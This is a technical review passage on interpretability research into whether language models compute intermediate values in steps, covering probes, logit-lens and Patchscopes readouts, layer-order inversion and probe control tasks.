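Problems with several steps are a more direct test. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on chains such as a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d. The model had to give c immediately. Calculations were modulo 23 (numbers start again at 0 after 22), so a random guess is right about 4% of the time. Training problems had up to five steps. The researchers removed test problems whose earlier steps matched those of a training problem, so that the model could not rely on memorised intermediate values.

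When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the model solved every test problem with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, which were longer than any it had trained on.

This model computed in steps. Lin and colleagues patched small blocks of hidden states and found that the important ones lay at the end of each equation, in deeper layers for later equations. To check what those states contained, they changed the example in two ways. Using a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10 alters the numbers but leaves d at 15, whereas a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4 makes it 9. Patching the states after the second equation had little effect in the first case and much more in the second, as expected if those states hold d itself. The model also lost its ability entirely when attention could reach only the current equation, and regained it quickly once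 attention could reach the result of the previous one.

The results changed when Lin and colleagues trained a model on equations in shuffled order. Even on test problems in the original order, it solved only 87% of those with three steps, 43% with five and 23% with six. Its errors were concentrated in problems where an equation subtracts a variable from a number, as in b = 3 − a. The table gives its accuracy on problems in the original order.

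| Equations that subtract a variable | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| One | 83% | 33% | 20% |
| Two | 35% | 8% | 4% |
| Three | – | 12% | 5% |
| Four | – | – | 3% |

The explanation Lin and colleagues give is that the model chains the numbers together. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, it can ignore the variables and compute 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. Any such problem comes down to a sum of the written numbers,

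answer = s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + s₃n₃ + …

where each s is +1 or −1. If no equation subtracts a variable, each sign is the one written in front of the number. But if the second equation is b = 3 − a, the answer becomes 4 + 3 − 6 − 2, and the 6 and the first 2 have changed sign because of something that happens later in the chain. A model that reads each sign off the page will get this wrong. A model that computes a, then b, then c has no such difficulty, and the accuracy of the stepwise model indeed varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables.

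Chaining also explains why the order of the equations barely affected the shuffled model's accuracy, since a sum is the same in any order. Lin and colleagues found further support by patching a larger GPT-2 model initialized from pretrained weights. In most three-step problems, only the number tokens and the output position influenced the answer. When an equation subtracted a variable, the variable's token also influenced it. The model therefore seems to need the intermediate value on only some prompts.

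Training can reduce this weakness. Accuracy on the hardest type rose to 47% when the training data contained 500,000 different five-step problem templates. After training on the task, a pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B model got 40% of that type right with the equations in order and 69% with them reversed. These scores are far above chance, so the models either learned to compute some intermediate values or got better at working out the signs.

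Lin and colleagues also tested four large models from 2024 on three-step problems, asking for the answer without any working. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. When the researchers turned the equations into word problems about apples, with the sentences in order, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 94% to 28%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 98% to 35%.

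The strongest evidence is that GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. If it were computing one value after another, nine steps should be harder than three. This evidence is still indirect, because the researchers examined only the large models' answers, not their hidden states. Expressions such as 6 − c may also be harder for these models even as single operations, in which case a stepwise method would fail on them too.

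The sticker problem subtracts a written number from a running total, and chaining handles this kind of problem well. Yu's chains are of the same kind, which may be why Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could solve most of them while the probes found hardly any intermediate values.

### How a parallel route can leave 62 behind

A sweep could find 62 even if the model finds 47 without using it, because models can form values they do not use. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token at every position, and text such as "Maya has 24 stickers and gets 38 more" often continues with the total. Having 62 ready after "more", before the text gets to her giving any away, would therefore help the model predict what comes next. Attention could then carry 62 to the last position, even if the model computes 47 from the original three numbers.

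Such a by-product would tend to appear before the answer, whether or not the answer depends on it. It needs only the first two numbers, so it can be complete sooner than the answer, which also needs the third.

Merin found a clear case of a value that a probe can read but the model does not use at that position. Qwen2.5-7B completed prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which never name the country. From layer 12 onwards, a probe at the last token identified the country with 92% to 100% accuracy. Yet replacing the entire hidden state there with one from a prompt about another country did not change the answer. The same replacement at the city's token changed the answer in about 85% of cases. The model therefore used the country at the city's token, and the probe read a leftover at the last token.

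In that example, the country does help to produce the capital. A second experiment tests whether an arithmetic result reaches the answer at all. Merin used two-step problems of the form a = k ± b, b = d₁ ± d₂, which the model had to answer directly. A probe could read b at the last prompt token with up to 58% accuracy. Merin then copied hidden states from a second problem with a different b into the first, at every layer and at all five positions between the equation for b and the start of the answer. If those positions carried b forward, the answer should have changed to match the new b. It did in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the token of one of the original numbers.

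So the model did not base its answer on the readable b, at least at those positions. The experiment does not show whether the model computes b again where it produces the answer and uses it there. It also does not show whether the probe detected b itself or only traces of the numbers that determine it.

An early 62 is also compatible with a parallel route if the model has a real route through 62 that contributes little to the answer. Suppose 47 gets eight points of its score from the range and last-digit routes and two from the route through 62, while the next-best number has five points. Without the route through 62, the model would still answer 47. If the shares were reversed, losing that route would leave 47 with two points, and the model would get the answer wrong. A sweep could look the same in both cases. Two-hop factual questions can likewise have both a direct route and a route through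 the bridge entity.

An early 62 is therefore stronger evidence for the sequential account if by-products are rare. Suppose again that 62 has a 95% chance of appearing first if the sequential account is true. Suppose also that models with parallel routes still form 62 as a by-product on 60% of prompts, and that it appears first on 90% of those. Then 62 has a 54% chance of appearing first if the sequential account is false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, which is weak evidence. We don't know how often by-products form on ordinary arithmetic prompts.

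### Heuristics inside a sequence

The evidence for heuristics does not refute the sequential account. The bag of heuristics, the digit groups and the helix all describe how a model carries out a single operation, while the sequential account is about how the result of one operation is used in the next. A model might use range and last-digit neurons to add 24 and 38 to get 62, then use similar neurons to subtract 15 and get 47.

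Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that seems to compute an intermediate value in parallel parts and then use it. The model has to find a month by adding two numbers, such as 6 and 8. It represents each number as positions on several circles, including ones with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and adds the positions on each circle separately and in parallel. Together, the resulting positions represent 14. The model then appears to use 14 to find the month, which would be February of the next year. The researchers found causal evidence for this second stage by altering the positions on all the circles at once.

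Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do something similar with (4 + 5) * 3. Its internal features for 4 + 5 push towards 9 as the output, as they would in a plain addition. But when other features represent that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also activate a path that uses 9 to reach 27. This fits both sides of the argument, because the model seems to produce the sum by default, as the by-product explanation requires, but also seems to use it here.

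A model can repeat this only a limited number of times because each further operation needs suitable neurons in deeper layers, as does the second hop of a factual question. If the neurons that add 24 and 38 are in layers 16 to 20, the model cannot send 62 back through them to subtract 15, even if it adds the two numbers earlier in the text.

Lin and colleagues' stepwise model learned to work within this limit by passing each result to an equation handled in deeper layers. Llama3-8B has heuristic neurons from layer 16 to the last layer, so it may have room for two operations in a row. The deeper neurons would then have to start from a total the model had just computed, but Nikankin and colleagues tested them only on numbers written in the prompt.

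## Can an answer appear without its intermediate, or before it?

A sweep that showed 47 without 62, or showed 47 at an earlier layer than 62, would be evidence against the sequential account, unless the readout had missed 62. Researchers have reported both patterns, mostly in questions where the intermediate is a person, a country or a word.

### Tasks that show the intermediate and tasks that don't

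Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models tasks of the form g(f(x)), where g is applied to the result of f. In one task, f maps an English word to its antonym and g translates the antonym into Spanish, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". In another, f maps a film to its director and g maps the director to their birth year, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new x. The prompts didn't name the functions, because words such as "the director of" might have encouraged the model to work in steps.

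The main analysis covers Llama 3 3B and 12 of the 18 tasks. These were the tasks with at least ten examples where the model got each step right on its own and also got the combination right. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to rank all tokens by score at each layer, and took the reciprocal of the rank. A token ranked first scores 1, a token ranked second 0.5 and a token ranked hundredth 0.01. To measure how visible an intermediate z was in an example, they took its highest score at any layer ℓ and any token position i from x to the end of the prompt:

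visibility(z) = max over i, ℓ of 1 / rank(z, i, ℓ)

They also counted the intermediate that a model would form if it applied the functions in the other order. For 2(x + 100), both x + 100 and 2x count as intermediates.

Averaged over all the solved examples, the scores peaked first for x, then for the intermediate, then for the answer, as expected. But this average combined two different patterns. In the antonym task, the English antonym became visible before its Spanish translation, a pattern Khandelwal and Pavlick call compositional. In the film task, the birth year appeared without any readable sign of the director, a pattern they call direct. The patterns differed between 2(x + 10) and 2(x + 100) even though the two have the same structure.

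In 82% of examples, the intermediate either ranked first or second at some point (a score of at least 0.5) or never reached the top ten (a score below 0.1). The figure was between 77% and 85% in four other models. However, the scale exaggerates the split between these two groups. An intermediate scores between them only if its best rank is from third to tenth, out of more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. One that peaks at rank 11 counts as almost absent, as does one that peaks at rank 50,000.

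Across tasks, the visibility of intermediates was only weakly related to accuracy, explaining 22% of its variance (r² = 0.22). Intermediates were also often visible in examples that the model got wrong. In Yu's Mistral model, by contrast, accuracy collapsed along with the chain of intermediate values.

The geometry of the model's word vectors was a better predictor of how visible the intermediate was. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single shift for each task that would move the input vector of any x close to the output vector of its answer. They fitted this shift on 100 examples per task and tested it on the rest. The better the shift worked, the less visible the intermediate was (r² = 0.65). This suggests that a model may treat a familiar combination, such as film to birth year, as a single relation and go straight to the answer.

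The correlation is based on only 12 tasks, three of which combine antonyms with translation. It may also partly reflect how similar the answers are to each other. Most directors' birth years begin with 19, so their vectors probably lie close together, and a single shift could land near all of them without using any information about the film.

### Is the intermediate missing or only unreadable?

The readout could be misleading on the film task in two ways. Khandelwal and Pavlick represented every value by its first token, so the lens could detect Martin Scorsese only through "Martin". A model could represent the director without favouring his first name as the next word. Llama 3 also splits the answer, 1942, into 194 and 2, so the lens tracked only the decade of the director's birth, which a model could often guess from the age of the film. Antonyms are usually single words, so they avoid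 the first problem.

The logit lens also fails entirely on some models, according to earlier work cited in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their analysis with a version of Patchscopes and found broadly similar patterns, but the correlation with geometry was weaker, with an r² of 0.30.

They also tested whether the model uses the intermediates by moving hidden states between tasks with different second steps. Suppose the donor problem asks for the German translation of the antonym of "excessive", and the target problem asks for the Spanish translation of the antonym of "bogus". If the transplanted state holds "insufficient", the model's answer to the target problem should shift towards "insuficiente", which neither problem would normally produce. On average, the model shifted towards such mixed answers, although it shifted slightly more towards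 the donor's German answer. Brauer and colleagues' atomic-number transplants had no donors like this, with a different second step from the target. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result with the same style of prompt. Inserting a representation of Canada into a prompt asking for the capital of Florence's country made the model favour Ottawa.

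In tasks about products and the companies that make them, a transplant had more effect on problems where the company was already visible. This suggests that a missing signal sometimes reflects a real difference in how the model reaches the answer. The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. When Khandelwal and Pavlick moved a state from 2(x + 10) to 2(x + 100), the donor's answer gained the most. The state may have held that answer, as they suggest, or it may have held the donor's x + 10, which the target problem would then have doubled.

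Two studies of models trained from scratch show that failing to detect an intermediate value is weak evidence that the model skipped it. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained small transformers on facts about invented people, asked questions such as "What was Bob's mother's employer?", and estimated how much information the models had stored. With 17 possible first relations, memorising every two-hop answer separately takes about 17 times as much storage as the single facts. Looking up one fact and then another takes about twice as much, because the second lookup needs its own copy of the facts in later layers. Both the storage estimates and the models' successes and failures on new questions best fitted two successive lookups, yet probes could not recover the intermediate person. Johnston and colleagues do not consider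 the storage estimates conclusive, but without them the failed probes would have wrongly suggested that the models had memorised each answer separately.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, observed a readable intermediate disappear during training. They trained an eight-layer model on two-hop questions but withheld many of the single facts behind them. Early in training, the model could complete some of the withheld facts and so name the bridge entity. It soon lost this ability, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions kept rising. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had switched to an internal form of the bridge entity that it could use but not put into words.

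### Answers that appear first

The clearest reports of answers that appear before their intermediates come from longer chains. Liu and colleagues used MQuAKE, a dataset of two- to four-hop questions that words each question several ways and records every fact in its chain. A four-hop question might be "What is the capital of the country where the spouse of the performer of Imagine was born?" The chain runs from Imagine through John Lennon, Yoko Ono and Japan to Tokyo.

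They kept only questions where the model got the whole chain and each fact in it right. For Llama 3 8B, this left 609 two-hop, 330 three-hop and 275 four-hop questions. For GPT-J-6B, an older and weaker model, it left 233, 133 and 42. They then used Patchscopes to read the last token of the subject (Imagine) and the last token of the question at every layer. For each entity, they recorded the first layer at which its name appeared in the output.

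Shallow layers often produce random text, which may name the right country or city by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore also reported results after discarding the 90% of outputs that least resembled the question. The table gives the average first layer at which each value appears for Llama 3 on four-hop questions, using the example chain as labels.

| Entity | Subject token, all outputs | Last token, all outputs | Subject token, filtered | Last token, filtered |
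|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bridge (Lennon) | 5.6 | 19.4 | 5.9 | 21.0 |
| Second bridge (Ono) | 5.6 | 13.2 | 3.3 | 15.4 |
| Third bridge (Japan) | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Answer (Tokyo) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |

At the last token, the order is completely reversed. But the sequential account doesn't require Lennon to appear there, since the model could identify him at "Imagine" and pass on only what it derives from him. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test, comparing the answer at the last token with the first bridge entity at the subject token. The answer still appeared first, at layer 4.2, while the bridge entity appeared at layer 5.6. They call this layer-order inversion.

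Inversion became more common as the chains got longer. Among questions where Patchscopes found both entities, the answer came strictly first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. In two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, so the averages alone don't show these inversions.

Liu and colleagues explain inversion with what they call a probabilistic recall-and-extract account. In shallow layers, the model recalls many facts that the context makes likely, including some from late in the chain. Deeper attention layers then extract what is relevant to the answer. Recall works "vertically", as successive layers build on what one token holds, and "horizontally", as later tokens draw on the accumulated context. By the end of the example question, the words "capital", "country" and "Imagine" might bring up Tokyo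 before the model has worked out who Lennon's wife was. Several paths can contribute to the same answer:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(path | question) × P(answer | path, question)

In the two-path account, one path computes the intermediate value and then the answer, while the other recalls the answer directly. Either path may dominate, so the account can explain why the intermediate usually appears before the answer and why it can also appear after it. Neither order therefore tests the account unless researchers can separately measure how much each path contributes.

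### How solid is the inversion?

The 70% figure covers only the 116 four-hop questions where Patchscopes found both entities. That makes 81 questions with an inversion, or 29% of the 275 that Llama 3 answered correctly. Where Patchscopes didn't find both entities, the missing one may have been absent from the hidden states, or it may have been present but Patchscopes failed to detect it. Each average in the table also covers only the questions where Patchscopes found that particular entity, so the averages for Lennon's position and Tokyo's may describe different sets of questions.

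The gap is also sensitive to noise. In the filtered results above, the answer's lead over the first bridge entity shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. A second filter, which kept the best tenth of the outputs for each question, left a lead of 0.8. In GPT-J, the answer had no lead even without a filter. On four-hop questions, the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.4 on average and the answer at layer 9.5.

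Noise matters so much here because a lucky guess can count as the first success. If random output named Tokyo at one layer in five, Tokyo would first appear at about the fifth layer on average, even if the model had not computed anything. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran into this problem when they used Patchscopes to read invented facts about invented people. Patchscopes named the right favourite board game in 27% of cases but the right favourite food in none. They attribute the successes to luck, since there were few possible games and the method got one try for every layer of the decoding model. Capitals and countries are also easy to guess. Luck alone doesn't obviously explain why inversion becomes more common with each hop, but longer chains may more often end in a common answer. Datasets that exclude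 guessable answers would help settle this.

The choice of token can reverse the result. In the filtered readings at the subject token, Lennon comes well before Tokyo, as the sequential account predicts, but the same 275 questions give the opposite order at the last token. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) show in *MicroLens* how misleading the last token can be. They asked Gemma-3-4B for the capital of the country or US state containing a given city, and read its hidden states with the Jacobian lens. In 77% of the 30 cases outside the US that the model got right, the capital appeared at the last token no later than the country. They note that a memorised link from city to capital would produce this pattern.

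Yet when another country replaced the original one at the city's own token, the model named the new country's capital in 98% of cases. The model could evidently use the country, which the lens could read at that token from about layer 15. The edit wrote in the new country at four times the strength of the old one, so it may have overridden a direct link that normally contributes. Even so, the order of appearance at the last token did not indicate that the country mattered so much.

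For US cities, the state appeared before the capital at the last token in 92% of cases, which is the usual order. Replacing the state at the city's token changed the answer to the new state's capital in 92% of cases, but replacing it at the last token did so in at most 8%. The order at the last token was therefore opposite for US and other cities, although the model responded to changes in the state or country at the city's token for both groups.

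Liu and colleagues also tested whether the early signal at the last token affects the answer. They ran each question once normally and once with random noise added to the subject's input vector. They then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, especially in longer chains. In Llama 3, they mattered much less than those at the subject.

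This considerably weakens the case for a direct path. The early last-token signal has little effect in Llama 3, the model whose averages show inversion, and more effect in GPT-J, whose averages show no inversion. The intervention also measures only information that comes from the subject. If "capital of the country" alone makes Tokyo likely, adding noise to "Imagine" leaves that guess intact, so copying the activation changes nothing. The early Tokyo in Llama 3 may therefore be such a guess, a chance output from Patchscopes, or a real but minor contribution to the answer.

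### What inversion means for ordinary sweeps

A genuine inversion would be stronger evidence than the usual order. If 47 forms while 62 exists nowhere in the model, the model did not compute that 47 from 62. To show that 62 is absent, a sweep would have to cover every token position with a readout that reliably detects 62, because the model might never copy 62 to the last token. Even then, the early 47 might be a guess that the model later confirmed using 62.

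Inversions and missing intermediates show that lens and Patchscopes readouts do not always show the intermediate first, so finding 62 first carries some information. These cases do not show that a model took a direct route when 62 did come first. But the world-city results suggest that a model can depend on an intermediate and still show the answer first at the token most sweeps read. The earlier by-product example assumed that a model working in steps shows 62 first 95% of the time, which gave a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If the true figure were 60% and the rival explanation's figure stayed at 54%, the ratio would be only 1.1.

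## Is the intermediate only easier to read than the answer?

Two values that form at the same layer can appear at different layers in a sweep if a probe needs a stronger signal to read one than the other. Suppose that 62 and 47 both start to build up at layer 10, and that each signal grows by 0.2 a layer. If a probe needs a signal of strength 1 to recover 62 but strength 2 to recover 47, it will find 62 at layer 15 and 47 at layer 20. For a signal that starts at layer s and grows by g a layer, a probe that needs strength θ succeeds at layer

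E = s + θ / g

The five-layer gap here comes entirely from the difference in θ. If both signals grew by 0.5 a layer, the same probe would find 62 at layer 12 and 47 at layer 14. The probe could even find the answer later if the answer formed first. If 47 had started at layer 7 and grown by 0.2 a layer, the probe would find it at layer 17, two layers after 62.

### Labels, ranges and tokens

A value is harder for a probe to predict when there are more possibilities to choose from. If a problem uses numbers from 0 to 9, the sum of two of them can take 19 values and the sum of three can take 28. A probe that ignores the hidden state and always guesses the most common value is right 10% of the time for two numbers and 7.5% for three. A training set of 1,600 problems also provides an average of 84 examples per value for two numbers but only 57 for three. An intermediate that combines fewer numbers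 than the answer is therefore easier to predict, other things being equal.

How unevenly the values occur can matter more than how many there are. Adding two random digits produces a carry 45% of the time, so a probe that always predicts "no carry" is right 55% of the time. A sweep with a threshold of 50% would detect the carry at the first layer, before the model had done any arithmetic.

*Addition in Four Movements* avoids that problem by using a much stricter threshold. It reports that carries and column sums become readable in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, and the digits of the result only in deeper layers. A carry has two possible values and a digit has ten, which may partly explain why carries become readable first. But a column sum has 19 possible values, so the number of values doesn't explain why column sums also become readable before the result.

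Regression probes predict a number directly instead of choosing a label. Researchers often score them by R², the share of a value's variance that the probe explains. If the three numbers in the sticker problem vary independently and have equal variance, the answer has 1.5 times the variance of the intermediate. A probe whose errors have the same variance as one of the numbers would score an R² of 0.5 on the intermediate and 0.67 on the answer. With errors of the same size, the answer therefore looks more readable than the intermediate, which is the opposite of what happens when a probe must name the exact value.

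The probe's scale also affects how easily a value can be read. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) fits its probes to the base-2 logarithm of each number. An error of 0.1 on that scale is about 7% of the number, which is 4.5 stickers for 62, 3.4 for 47 and 45 for 620. If the probe has to give the exact whole number, small values will be easier to read than large ones.

Tokenization can make a comparison unfair. Gemma 2, for example, writes numbers one digit at a time. If it works out the 7 of 47 only after writing the 4, a probe for the whole number cannot find 47 at the last prompt token. Comparing the first digits of 62 and 47 would be fairer. Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so the problem doesn't arise in the sticker example, but it does with an intermediate of 1,240 and an answer of 620.

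The signals can also differ in strength. Merin measured how much of the variation in hidden states a value accounts for after copies of the inputs are removed. Values that Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B were about to write accounted for 11% to 15%, while an intermediate that the looped model Ouro-1.4B never writes accounted for less than 1%. The models and tasks differ, but these results suggest that the answer may often be easier to read than the intermediate near the end of the model. Unequal readability could then hide a real sequence as easily as it could create a false one.

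### Number codes and the choice of probe

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* shows most clearly that the choice of probe matters. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan applied four probes to the same hidden states in Gemma 2 2B as it solved three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. Each probe had to recover the first digit of the sum from the state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote the result. The 800 problems were balanced over eight possible first digits, so a guess would be right about one time in eight.

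A linear regression, which multiplies the hidden state by one set of weights and rounds the result, did poorly at all 26 layers. Three other probes reached about 92% in the last four or five layers: a small neural network, a logistic classifier with separate weights for each digit, and a probe that projected the state onto a plane and read the digit from the angle. A researcher who used only the regression would have concluded that the model never formed the answer.

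The logistic classifier is also linear, so the regression's failure does not mean that reading the digit requires a complex probe. Sun and colleagues found that the digits lie roughly on a circle in the deeper layers. A regression with one output projects that circle onto a line. If 0 is at the top and the line is vertical, 1 and 9 land on the same point, as do 2 and 8. No line puts all ten digits in the right order. A classifier with ten sets of weights can instead give each digit its own direction, along which that digit lies further than any other.

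The difference was even larger on solutions written in free-form text. The regression identified the next digit the model would write 3% of the time, compared with 66% for the circular probe, 85% for the neural network and 87% for the logistic classifier. Sun and colleagues found the same overall pattern in Phi-3, which has a different tokenizer.

Probes for numbers as the model first receives them show the same problem. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tried to recover each whole number from 0 to 999 from its input vector. A model has only one such vector per number, so an ordinary classifier would never have seen the numbers in the test. The researchers therefore built an assumption about how the vectors encode numbers into each probe. One assumed sine and cosine waves with different periods,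 another assumed binary digits, and two used regression on the number or its logarithm.

The wave version of the probe was nearly perfect in most models and consistently better than the others. It got nothing right when Kadlčík and colleagues used random vectors or shuffled which vector belonged to which number, so the pattern came from the models' own vectors rather than from the probe. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the result to every layer of six models and treats even the best probe's accuracy as a lower limit on how precisely a model represents a number.

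The exception is OLMo 2 32B. The wave probe did badly on it, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. The model must represent the numbers accurately in some form that the probe was not designed to read.

Readability can also vary between numbers in one model. In Llama 3 1B, the wave probe misread only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the vectors for these numbers to fit the wave pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This small experiment suggests that values that are hard for a probe to read are sometimes hard for the model to use too.

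A model may well encode an intermediate and an answer differently. To finish the sticker problem, later layers could use a rough magnitude for 62, while the output layer needs the exact token for 47. A regression probe would read the magnitude well but the token poorly, so it would detect 62 at an earlier layer than 47 whatever order the model computed them in.

### Information that a limited reader can use

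It may seem odd that a value becomes easier to read in later layers, since the model receives no new information about the problem after the prompt. Information theory makes this precise. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and the data processing inequality states that no function t can increase it:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

If the hidden states at an early layer contain 24, 38 and the words that link them, they already contain all the information about 62, so later layers can't add any.

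Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that this measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Their example is an encrypted message. In theory it holds as much information as the original, because someone with enough computing power could decrypt it, but it's useless to anyone who can't. They define information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader may use. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average error, measured as −log of the probability given to the right value, that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information, or V-information, is

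I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with normally distributed errors, it is R² multiplied by the variance of Y. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow with processing. For example, decrypting a message makes its content available to an ordinary reader.

Transformer layers can also put information into a form that is easier for a probe to use. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues could read the digits of both inputs at layer 5, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. Those digits determine the sum, yet even the neural network probe recovered the first digit of the sum well only in much deeper layers. The information needed for the sum was present at layer 5, but not in a form that the probe could turn into the sum.

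Usable information also corrects for lucky guesses, because H_V(Y) reflects how common each value is. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) uses it with linear probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B, where plain test accuracy did not adequately separate the layers. However, raw amounts of usable information are not directly comparable across quantities. The carry from adding two random digits holds about 1 bit and their sum about 4, so a threshold of 2 bits would eventually detect the sum but never the carry. Dividing by H_V(Y) could help by giving the share of each quantity's information that the probe recovers, although the choice of V would still make some encodings easier to recover than others.

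Under this theory, an emergence layer is the layer where a value becomes usable by the probe, which may not be where it becomes usable by the model's next layer. Attention heads and MLPs may be able to use 47 in a form that a linear probe cannot, or they may not use a 62 that the probe decodes easily. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes both situations in a transformer that counts objects in images. In the middle layers, changing the hidden states at the objects altered the model's count, although a linear probe could barely decode the count there. In the final layers, the probe decoded the count accurately, but changing those states had no effect. If language models behave similarly, a probe may date one value too late and the other too early.

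### Control tasks

A probe may also score well because of what it learned during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between the two scores:

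selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task but 71.2% on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The neural network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because the network learned random labels almost as well as real ones.

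Which layer scores higher can depend on whether we measure accuracy or selectivity. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. A layer sweep has the same problem whenever some layers preserve the prompt's numbers more clearly than others.

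For the sticker problem, a control task could assign a random number to each pair of inputs, so that 24 and 38 always go with, say, 71. Merin tried something close to this in Qwen2.5-7B. One token before the model wrote an intermediate, a probe read four random functions of the two inputs as accurately as it read their real sum, at 99% to 100%. The selectivity was close to zero, so the probe's accuracy was not evidence of addition. But the model then wrote the correct intermediate in 91% of prompts, so low selectivity is not evidence that a value is absent.

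It is also hard to match control tasks between an intermediate and an answer. If each number in the problem can take 40 values, the intermediate depends on one of 1,600 possible pairs, while the answer depends on one of 64,000 possible triples. With the same amount of training, a probe can memorise a much larger share of the pairs. The control score would then be higher for the intermediate, 62, than for the answer, 47, and reporting only the real scores would hide this advantage.

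A control should target whatever shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written solution will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the solution, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, while another shuffles the real labels within each position. At the layers used in the main analysis, all 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent in a layer sweep would be to shuffle the intermediates among problems with the same answer.

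Several researchers doubt that random labels are a good baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, because a word such as "love" must always have the same label even though it can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those tested, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. Random labels are easier to learn from a hidden state that preserves each word's identity, so the control score depends on the model as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which accounts for the effort of learning them and requires less tuning.

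### A precedent in BERT

Researchers have inferred a sequence of computations from layer order before. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether the layers of BERT, an influential early transformer, follow the same order as the stages of older language software. That software often labelled parts of speech first, then analysed grammar, then worked out who did what to whom, and finally identified which expressions referred to the same thing.

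They trained a series of probes for each task. Each probe could draw on all layers up to layer ℓ, and they recorded the improvement Δ(ℓ) that came from adding that layer. They then averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers that brought a larger improvement:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

In the 24-layer version of BERT, the tasks followed the traditional order. A second measure, based on which layers the probes relied on most, showed the same trend. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) later found a similar order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, although the information for a single task was spread over several layers.

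Tenney and colleagues noted that a probe doesn't show how a model uses a pattern, and that probes could solve many examples in the first few layers from shallow cues. Individual sentences also broke the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified Toronto as a city. They switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying Toronto as the thing being "smoked", a step that is supposed to come after classifying it.

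The strongest challenge came from Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*. They reproduced the original findings but argued that, besides their place in the pipeline, the tasks differed in how often a probe had to connect words that are far apart. BERT tends to resolve such examples in higher layers, so the order of the tasks could depend on how many of them each dataset contained.

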